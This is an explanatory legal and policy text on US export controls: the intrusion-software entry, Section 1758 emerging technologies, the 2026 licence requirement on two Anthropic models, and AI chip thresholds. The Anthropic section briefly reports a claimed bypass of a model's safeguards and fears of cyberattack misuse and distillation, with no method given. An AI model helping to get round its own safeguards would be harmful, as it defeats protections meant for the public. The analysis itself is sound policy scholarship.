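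There is little evidence that the controls reduced spyware sales. The three companies Wolf named were European, so American law had limited reach over them. The European Union has listed intrusion items since 2015, yet Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Israel is outside the Arrangement but automatically adopts its lists. In 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, then substantially reduced its licence requirements a few months later.

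Despite these cases, the entry may have deterred some sales, though sales that companies never attempted are hard to count. It also gave prosecutors a rule to enforce. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence.

In November 2021, two weeks after publishing the interim rule, BIS put NSO Group, the best-known spyware company and the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone spyware, on the Entity List. Because BIS listed the company by name, it did not need a definition of intrusion software.

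The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026, shows no changes to ACE since May 2022. In June 2026, officials acted over the cyber abilities of two Anthropic models by letter, without amending ACE.

The intrusion software category was broad from the start because its drafters described techniques that spies, researchers and antivirus companies all use. BIS's 2015 proposal would have extended the category's reach by removing licence exceptions, and would have applied to penetration testers, security companies and individual researchers sharing unpublished work. Public comments stopped the proposal before it took effect. Later exemptions narrowed the controls by purpose and recipient, but the 2013 definition remains in place.

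## Emerging and foundational technologies in US export law, 2018 to 2026

The governments that wrote the intrusion software entry gave it a technical definition that turned out to be too broad. In Section 1758, Congress instead told the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and left officials to define the phrase. BIS never did, but most of the controls it has issued under this authority are very narrow.

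### What Section 1758 requires

The text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, requires that a technology be "essential to the national security of the United States" and not already fall under the other control lists that make up most of the definition of critical technologies. Congress did not define "national security", as Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* pointed out.

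The President leads the search for these technologies, together with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. Officials draw on public information, classified intelligence, industry advisers and what CFIUS has learned from reviewing deals. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. No single factor is decisive, so officials could still control a technology that foreign companies already sell. The process must include public notice and a comment period.

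Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary must impose "appropriate controls". The Secretary chooses how strict they are, but must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

The Secretary can publish a regulation or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress set no time limit on interim controls and did not say whether they can come before the comment period. The comment period is part of the identification stage, which suggests officials should hear from the public first, but an interim measure would be of little use if it always had to wait. Officials relied on Section 1758 for their June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

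The Secretary may not use Section 1758 to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects informational materials such as publications and films. The Secretary also does not have to require licences when a company sells a finished product with the documentation that all its customers get, or when it contributes to a technical standard.

Finally, the State Department must propose that the relevant international regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, control each identified technology. If the regime has not done so after three years, officials decide whether the United States should keep controlling the technology alone. When only one country controls a product, buyers may simply turn to suppliers in another.

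### The notice of November 2018

BIS began by asking the public for help. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) named 14 categories in which it would look for technologies to control:

1. biotechnology
2. AI and machine learning
3. positioning, navigation and timing
4. microprocessors
5. advanced computing
6. data analytics
7. quantum information and sensing
8. logistics
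9. additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing
10. robotics
11. brain-computer interfaces
12. hypersonics
13. advanced materials
14. advanced surveillance

Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) observed that these largely matched the technologies in a Defense Department report on China from earlier that year.

BIS listed 11 examples under AI, including methods such as neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms, and tasks such as computer vision, speech processing, machine translation and "planning (e.g., scheduling, game playing)". It also listed expert systems (for example, teaching systems), voice cloning and deepfakes, AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. Its only example under advanced computing was memory-centric logic, which means designing a computer around its memory.

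If BIS had turned these headings directly into list entries, the controls would have been absurdly broad, covering chess programs as game playing and airline timetable software as scheduling. Most of this technology needed a licence only for embargoed countries, countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism, and restricted uses or users. A new entry would have required one for China at the very least. Under the deemed export rule, a company in Seattle could then have needed a licence before letting a Chinese engineer on a work visa read its unpublished code for a chess program.

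The 2018 notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step that binds nobody. BIS listed broad categories in which it would look for specific technologies to control, and did not propose controlling whole categories. It also said it would not extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

BIS asked the public how to define an emerging technology, how mature one should be before it is worth controlling, and how controls would affect American leadership. It first allowed 30 days for comment, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 after several requests for more time. In August 2020 it asked similar questions about foundational technologies. Several commenters on this second notice asked for specific parameters for what counted as foundational. BIS later replied that the parameters they proposed did not meaningfully separate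 foundational technologies from emerging ones.

### What BIS put on the list

BIS reports 46 multilateral controls and one unilateral control under Section 1758 on its *Emerging Technology Division* page. The multilateral controls were agreed in two international regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. Governments in the Australia Group coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

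| Date | Entries | Regime | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Wassenaar | Includes post-quantum cryptography, underwater listening equipment and software that restarts chips after an electromagnetic pulse |
| June 2020 | 25 | Australia Group | 24 precursor chemicals and single-use chambers for growing cells |
| October 2020 | 6 | Wassenaar | Includes tools that extract data from locked devices, monitoring software for police and software for making advanced chips |
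| October 2021 | 1 | Australia Group | Software for designing and building genetic elements from digital sequences |
| August 2022 | 4 | Wassenaar | Design software for an advanced type of transistor, two semiconductor materials and an engine technology |
| January 2023 | 4 | Australia Group | Marine toxins |
| December 2024 | 1 | Australia Group | Machines that make peptides automatically |

More than half of the 46 entries are precursor chemicals that BIS added in one rule, so the total makes the programme look larger than it was. None of the entries covers an AI method or model. The closest are software for designing and making chips.

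It is also unclear how much Section 1758 contributed. The United States would have had to list those 15 items under any statute because of its Wassenaar commitments. Section 1758 may have prompted American diplomats to propose some of them, but the tally does not record who proposed each item.

### The geospatial entry

The only unilateral control is also the only one about neural networks. BIS announced it in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which took effect on publication, 6 January 2020, and accepted comments afterwards. The new entry, ECCN 0D521, required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The only licence exception was for certain exports to or by US government agencies.

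The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, an AI model often used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points in space, such as a laser scan of a landscape). The software also had to have all four features that BIS described.

Suppose a company in Colorado sells a program that finds lorries in satellite photographs and laser scans. The first feature is a graphical interface in which an analyst marks lorries as positive samples and other objects as negative samples. The second adjusts the pictures of lorries to the same size, colouring and orientation, so that the neural network does not have to learn what a lorry looks like from every angle. The third trains the network on the samples. The fourth uses the trained network to find lorries in new photographs by matching their rotational pattern with the pattern in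 the samples.

This company needed a licence to sell its program even to a British mapping agency, but a small change could take the program outside the entry:

- If the analyst typed commands instead of using a graphical interface, the program would lack the first feature.
- If it adjusted size and orientation but left the colours alone, it would lack the second.
- If the company sold only the finished lorry-finding network, the buyer would have no training software, and the entry covered only training software. A foreign army might well prefer the finished network.
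- If the company put the source code online for anyone to download, the published exclusion would apply.

A general machine-learning library was probably outside the entry from the start, because nobody specially designed it for geospatial work. The entry therefore did almost no harm to open-source developers or academics. It also did little to stop a determined seller, who could have avoided it by dropping one feature, much like the manufacturer of the 9.9-kilogram drone.

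The control was temporary because BIS had put the software in the 0Y521 series, a holding area for items that seem to need control but have no entry of their own. An item stays there for a year, and BIS can extend that twice if the government has proposed the item to an international regime. The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic stopped the members from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time for discussion in 2021. They did not reach consensus afterwards, and a further extension would have required a formal finding by the head of BIS that it served national security or foreign policy. The control expired in January 2023, and software that matched the entry became EAR99.

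BIS did not mention Section 1758 in its 2020 rule imposing this control, and lawyers speculated about whether it covered the first official "emerging technology". By the second extension, in January 2022, BIS was using that term and describing the control as consistent with Section 1758.

### One label instead of two

Members of Congress thought that BIS was moving much too slowly. In June 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised BIS in a report. WorldECR's *Unfinished Business* (2021) summarises the Commission's complaints that BIS had produced neither a full list nor a clear method for making one, and had made even less progress on foundational technologies. The Commission worried that this would make it harder for CFIUS to screen deals. It admitted that the list was among the hardest parts of the statute to carry out, and suggested that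 even a published method would help.

In May 2022, BIS announced that it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and call them all "Section 1758 technologies". The announcement appeared in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule about four marine toxins. BIS said that arguments over the label had sometimes delayed controls. It also said that Congress had defined neither term and had not required BIS to treat them differently, so there were "no legal differences between the two terms".

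BIS used the toxins as its example. Algae, corals and bacteria make them naturally, so the toxins themselves are hardly emerging, but new methods that made them easier to isolate and purify could count as emerging. BIS added that one company may already be using a technology that its competitors are still developing.

Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* counted 38 technologies that BIS had controlled as emerging by then, and none as foundational. The law firm thought BIS had roughly treated technologies as emerging if they had no list entry yet, and as foundational if they had one but might need stricter controls. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, feared that BIS would neglect older technologies without the foundational label. He reminded BIS that Congress had accepted controls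 on emerging and foundational technologies in 2018 in place of CFIUS review of joint ventures abroad.

BIS was right that the label it chose made no difference to exporters, who need to know only whether a list entry applies. McCaul's objection was about what officials would look for, and the record since then partly supports him. Between the announcement and the end of 2024, the tally grew by nine multilateral entries. The new label also made the category circular, because a Section 1758 technology is now whatever officials identify under Section 1758. People outside government therefore cannot use the term to predict what officials will identify next.

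The toxins also show how a short entry can affect researchers. BIS proposed to control them unilaterally and asked for comments, then listed them in January 2023 after the Australia Group had agreed (Federal Register, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings*, 2023). In its proposal, BIS pointed out that another entry, 1E001, would expand without any change to its own text, because it already covered technology for developing or producing anything in the toxins entry. A biologist who studies shellfish poisoning may therefore have to consider export law before sending unpublished purification methods to a colleague abroad, unless the fundamental research exclusion applies.

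### Quantum computers and chip-making tools

In September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide controls that were much more ambitious than most of the tally. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists four groups of items:

- quantum computers, with the components, materials, software and technology for developing and maintaining them
- machines for producing advanced semiconductor devices
- technology for gate-all-around transistors, which go into high-performance chips
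- 3D-printing equipment for metal parts

Few of these items were on an international regime's list. BIS instead coordinated with allied governments that were adopting similar controls. Exporters can ship to countries with equivalent rules under a new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls. BIS cited Section 1758 in the rule as the source of its duty to propose the items to the relevant regime, but it imposed the controls without waiting for the regime to act or for public comments.

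BIS took more care over researchers here than in many earlier rules. The deemed export rule could have forced laboratories to stop foreign staff from working on projects they had already started. BIS exempted some releases of technology to these staff to avoid disrupting ongoing research, and issued a general licence for others on condition that employers report on them every year. The licence gave employers a new duty to track which foreign staff received what.

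BIS's tally includes none of these controls, perhaps because they do not fit easily under either of its headings, since several governments had adopted them but no regime had. The tally also omits the chip controls of October 2022 and the controls on two kinds of laboratory equipment that BIS published in January 2025. It is therefore far too low as a measure of how much the United States restricts new technology.

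### The White House list

The White House publishes a separate list of "critical and emerging technologies", whose name is easily confused with that of the legal category. The current version is part of the National Security Science and Technology Strategy of August 2026. According to the strategy, the listed technologies are or may become critically important to national security. The list is meant to be narrower than the full set of technologies relevant to national security.

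The 2026 version has 14 headings, as did the BIS notice of 2018, and many of them overlap. Both include biotechnology, quantum technology, hypersonics, and positioning, navigation and timing. The 2026 version also has nuclear energy, directed energy and "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". The last heading reflects a change in official vocabulary that matters for AI safety law.

The headings in the White House list have no legal force of their own under the EAR. A company that works on "space technologies" doesn't need an export licence unless a list entry, an end-use rule or a letter covers its product. BIS reproduces the White House list at the top of the page that holds its tally, so a reader could easily mistake it for a list of controlled items.

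Research funders and universities can use such a list to decide quickly which projects to examine more closely, for instance before they approve a foreign partner. This is reasonable if it leads only to a closer look. But a university that delayed every partnership under "super intelligence and autonomy" would hold up a project on warehouse robots whose results anyone will be able to read, even though export law would not restrict it. The researchers could not ask BIS for a licence to remove the delay, because the university itself would have imposed it.

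People outside universities use the list in a similar way. When BIS gave only a vague description of a rule it was preparing in June 2026, a chemical security blogger checked the 2024 version of the White House list for clues to what the rule might cover.

### The rule of June 2026

BIS had been planning that rule since at least 2024, when Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024) reported a planned item called "Section 1758 Technologies: Proposed Controls; Request for Comments". In September 2025, the same outlet's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that BIS planned to publish a proposal in December 2025. The official description gave little detail beyond "changes based on Section 1758 technology controls".

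On 4 June 2026 the rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations, under the title "Critical Technologies Controls". *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that it is now an interim final rule. The change from the earlier plan is significant because an interim final rule can bind exporters before anyone has commented on it.

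It is unclear what happened to the rule next. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which covers BIS's plans for the second half of the year, does not mention it. BIS's tally lists nothing later than December 2024, although the page cites the White House strategy of August 2026. These omissions do not prove that the rule is still under review, especially since the tally leaves out other controls. If it is, the review has lasted six months. The same office reviewed the September 2024 controls in about two months, from 11 June to 13 August, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

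A delay could have ordinary causes. Miller & Chevalier describe BIS as relatively inactive from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, and mention staff turnover and a long government shutdown. They also say the government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy. Trade talks with China had already led BIS to suspend another rule.

Section 1758 left "emerging and foundational technologies" undefined, and in 2018 BIS proposed headings that could have covered much of the software industry. The category then grew mostly through small technical entries agreed with other governments, until the broader controls of September 2024. It captured makers of chemicals, chip-design software and laboratory machines, and some scientists who share unpublished methods. Officials kept it narrow by writing specific entries, and the only control on neural networks lapsed for lack of agreement abroad. But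 those limits came largely from how BIS chose to use the statute, and BIS could impose interim controls by letter throughout the period.

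## The June 2026 licence requirement for two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic mostly limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, according to DW. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign person. Officials had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

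### From the letter to its withdrawal

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restrictions applied to sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States, including Anthropic employees. They would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

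Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone in the world that night.

In a second letter on 26 June, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

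The US withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, ending a licence requirement that had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again from 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had promised in return. It would look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The commitments therefore extended beyond the two models that had needed a licence. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

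### What each side said

Administration officials blamed Anthropic. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also wanted the government to have time to strengthen its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

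Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards. The technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

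The two sides disagreed about the facts and about which facts mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could use. It could ask whether a model lets an adversary do something new, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic relied on the first test when it pointed to other public models. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the second test, because a government cannot take back an ability that has already spread, and may act too late if it waits for proof that the ability is new. But nearly every leading model has some sensitive ability, so the second test would cover many more models.

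Lutnick's letter adopted neither test. If officials cared only about dangerous abilities, they should have restricted every model that had them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

### What the government had to show

Lutnick cited Section 1758, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. He did not explain how either provision applied.

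Either provision would have been enough by itself, but under both the government also had to show that a model is an item covered by the EAR and that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

### The model as an item

The EAR defines an "item" as a good, software or technology. Rozenshtein thinks that a model's weights, the billions of numbers set through training, fit this definition most easily. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. BIS had created a list entry for some weights in January 2025 but was not enforcing it.

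Lutnick's letter, however, named the models rather than their weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a first for Commerce. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, make or use an item, but Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was needed for. The government could answer that nobody can run Fable 5 without its weights, so the weights are information needed to use the model. That argument supports controlling the weights better than it supports controlling access through a chat window.

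The government could also treat the model as software, which the EAR cover even without a list entry. But that would weaken its case against foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed export rule, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, excludes object code. A trained model is closer to object code than to source code, since a computer runs it and people cannot read it as they can source code.

The government was probably right that the EAR cover the weights of an unpublished model. That would justify a licence requirement for an engineer from India who handles the weights at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, but would not by itself justify one for ordinary users.

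### A prompt as a release

If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in her code, her question goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs. The weights never leave the server, and she never sees them.

According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code orally or in writing. A programmer who uses Fable 5 to find a bug learns where the bug is, but nothing about how to build the model. BIS also said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

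BIS had published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in which customers use programs or computing power on somebody else's servers:

- In January 2009, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. It could still need a licence if it knew that it was helping someone build missiles, or chemical or biological weapons.
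- In January 2011, BIS considered a provider's foreign technicians, who might see controlled data that customers had stored. It decided that the provider was not making a deemed export, because it was not the exporter of its customers' data.
- In November 2014, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", even when foreign government users ran encryption software that they would have needed a licence to download.

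The 2014 opinion is closest to the Toronto programmer's case, since she too sends data to a server and gets processed data back. The 2011 opinion is less helpful to Anthropic because Anthropic's foreign engineers work with the company's own weights, not customers' files.

BIS can depart from its advisory opinions, which are not statutes. It wrote these opinions for particular companies and warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different duties. None of the companies had asked about a program that could write attack code on request. But Mayer Brown notes that the industry had relied on the opinions for years and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic that BIS had abandoned them.

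Congress was also considering a bill that would give BIS this power by letting it regulate remote access to an item as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The bill had not become law by 25 June 2026, when the campaign group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to close a "dangerous loophole".

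Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have the power. The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in January, but courts give little weight to bills that have not passed, and Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. The bill would not have settled the whole dispute, because the model would still have to be an item, and officials would have to find that using it "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS's November 2026 rule about remote access to chips attached the licence requirement to supplying the chips.

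### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government has two serious replies. One is that access might gradually give away the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A foreign laboratory that asks Fable 5 enough questions can copy some of its abilities. Anthropic has often accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this.

Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good answer for foreign users in the United States, but it doesn't help the programmer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For her, the number of questions matters more. Distillation takes a massive number of them, so it might justify limits on bulk users, but it hardly justifies requiring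 a licence for someone asking about one bug.

Rozenshtein suggests a stronger reply, that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. If Fable 5 sent a user in Shanghai unpublished instructions for developing intrusion software, the answer might fall under the list entry that grew out of the 2013 Wassenaar agreement. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it added that there "may be export of technology" in cloud computing even without an export of software.

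This argument does not need a new reading of "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter also stopped foreigners from making harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. Officials could defend such a broad ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Whether the filters could do so depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

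### Whether Anthropic had published the model

Anthropic could argue that the published exclusion applies because the public could use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, but it has an obvious weakness. The exclusion covers material that people can freely pass on, and Anthropic's customers could pass on only the model's answers because they never received the model itself.

The exclusion does create a difficulty for the government. If answering one person's question releases the model to that person, then answering questions from hundreds of millions of people looks a lot like publishing the model. If answering questions does not publish the model because users never receive it, then it is hard to see how answering them exports the model.

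### Interim control without the earlier steps

Section 1758 was the better of Lutnick's two grounds for a worldwide requirement because it is not limited to particular countries. Congress also listed informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control, and Lutnick had done that.

But Congress provided these controls for technologies that officials have already identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. They requested answers by 26 June in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

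Urgency is a fair reason to postpone the public comments but not to leave out the other departments, which officials could consult privately and quickly.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not need the same sign-off as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review. That may well be true of letters under the EAR's end-use rules. But Section 1758 has its own interagency process for identifying a technology, and Kessler's comparison does not explain why Lutnick could skip it.

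Harvard Law Review describes the protection for informational materials as a limit that the EAR lack, but the protection applies here because Lutnick relied on Section 1758, which contains it. It is uncertain how much the protection would help. A model's answers look more like informational materials than the model does, but the exception traditionally covers works that already exist, and Fable 5 generates its answers on request.

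### A rule about a few countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific" exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every export of the two Anthropic models to any foreign person, including the programmer in Toronto.

The government's best argument is that access is easy to divert. An intelligence officer in Beijing could borrow a Canadian's account without smuggling anything. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

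But the officer could just as easily borrow an American's account, which the letter did not restrict. If a risk of diversion in any one country justifies requiring a licence for all countries, the rule's list of countries has little purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

BIS could have written a narrower rule. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a temporary classification that BIS used for geospatial software in 2020. That would have required BIS to publish the technical features that worried it, and other developers could have checked their own models against them.

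### Who lost access

The letter imposed a legal duty only on Anthropic. Its foreign employees, apart from permanent residents and others whom the EAR do not count as foreign persons, could no longer use the models they worked on. Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees might include researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on the ChinaTalk podcast (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*) that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technology controls from the deemed export rule. Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's staff, and at first exempted them only for Mythos 5.

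Foreign customers lost access too, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that when American controls are too strict, buyers turn to other suppliers, as they did with encryption and commercial satellites.

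Americans lost access even though the letter did not restrict them. BIS had told cloud companies in 2009 that they need not ask about nationality, so Anthropic had little reason to build a system that could check it for hundreds of millions of users. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few customers whose staff's nationality it could verify, but it had received the letter late on a Friday with a threat of prosecution, and a mistake could have been a crime.

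The letter also put pressure on other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials their models before release. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel a developer to take part. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow that path. Developers who decline therefore risk a letter like Anthropic's, which makes the scheme less voluntary in practice.

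Members of both parties objected to this way of governing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, criticised ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

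### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the letter. The company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

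Legion's case was difficult because BIS is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion could not simply ask a judge to decide whether the letter was reasonable. It argued instead that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute and other laws, and it also invoked the protection for informational materials.

The court never ruled on these arguments. Anthropic restored access a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that the case was moot, as the gun-file case became once the State Department stopped regulating the files. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, since American courts sometimes still decide a case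 if the defendant could easily resume the conduct. Anthropic had the most direct interest in suing over the letter, but it negotiated instead.

So no court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, whether officials can impose an interim control before they identify a technology, or whether a rule about a few countries' spies can justify requiring a licence for all foreigners. Another developer that receives such a letter could make the same arguments as Legion but would have no ruling to rely on. It would also have the same reason to settle, because a court case usually takes much longer than 18 days.

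The government used a letter, without changing the published rules, to extend the category of emerging technology to two named models and everyone who used them. The letter bound only Anthropic, but it cut off the company's foreign staff and customers, along with the Americans Anthropic could not tell apart from them. Negotiations narrowed and then ended the restrictions in exchange for promises from Anthropic, leaving the government's reading of the law untested.

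## Advanced computing chips and remote computing

Lutnick's letter named two models without defining them technically. BIS, by contrast, has since October 2022 defined the AI chips it controls by numbers that an engineer can check against a data sheet. It has changed those numbers several times, partly because Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, kept designing new ones that fell just below the limits.

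### How BIS measures a chip

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the arithmetic and swaps results with the others, so the speed of training depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast they exchange data. BIS measures calculating speed by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically do per second at most. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Engineers count each one as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip handles. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

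Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, here 312 trillion, so TPP is easier to calculate by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. The A100's successor, the H100, has an advertised speed of 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

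### The October 2022 rule

In August 2022 officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. That October BIS published a general definition of the restricted chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which also restricted computers containing such chips and some machines for making the chips. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2022), BIS chose not to use Section 1758, which requires a comment period, because it considered the rule urgent.

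The new list entry, ECCN 3A090, covered chips that met two tests. A chip had to score at least 4,800 on what BIS now calls TPP, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The A100 scored 4 per cent above the first limit, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The licence requirement covered only China and did not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in Nvidia's California offices could go on working with the technology.

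Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They had the same TPP as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so they needed no licence. The slower links meant that chips took somewhat longer to exchange results.

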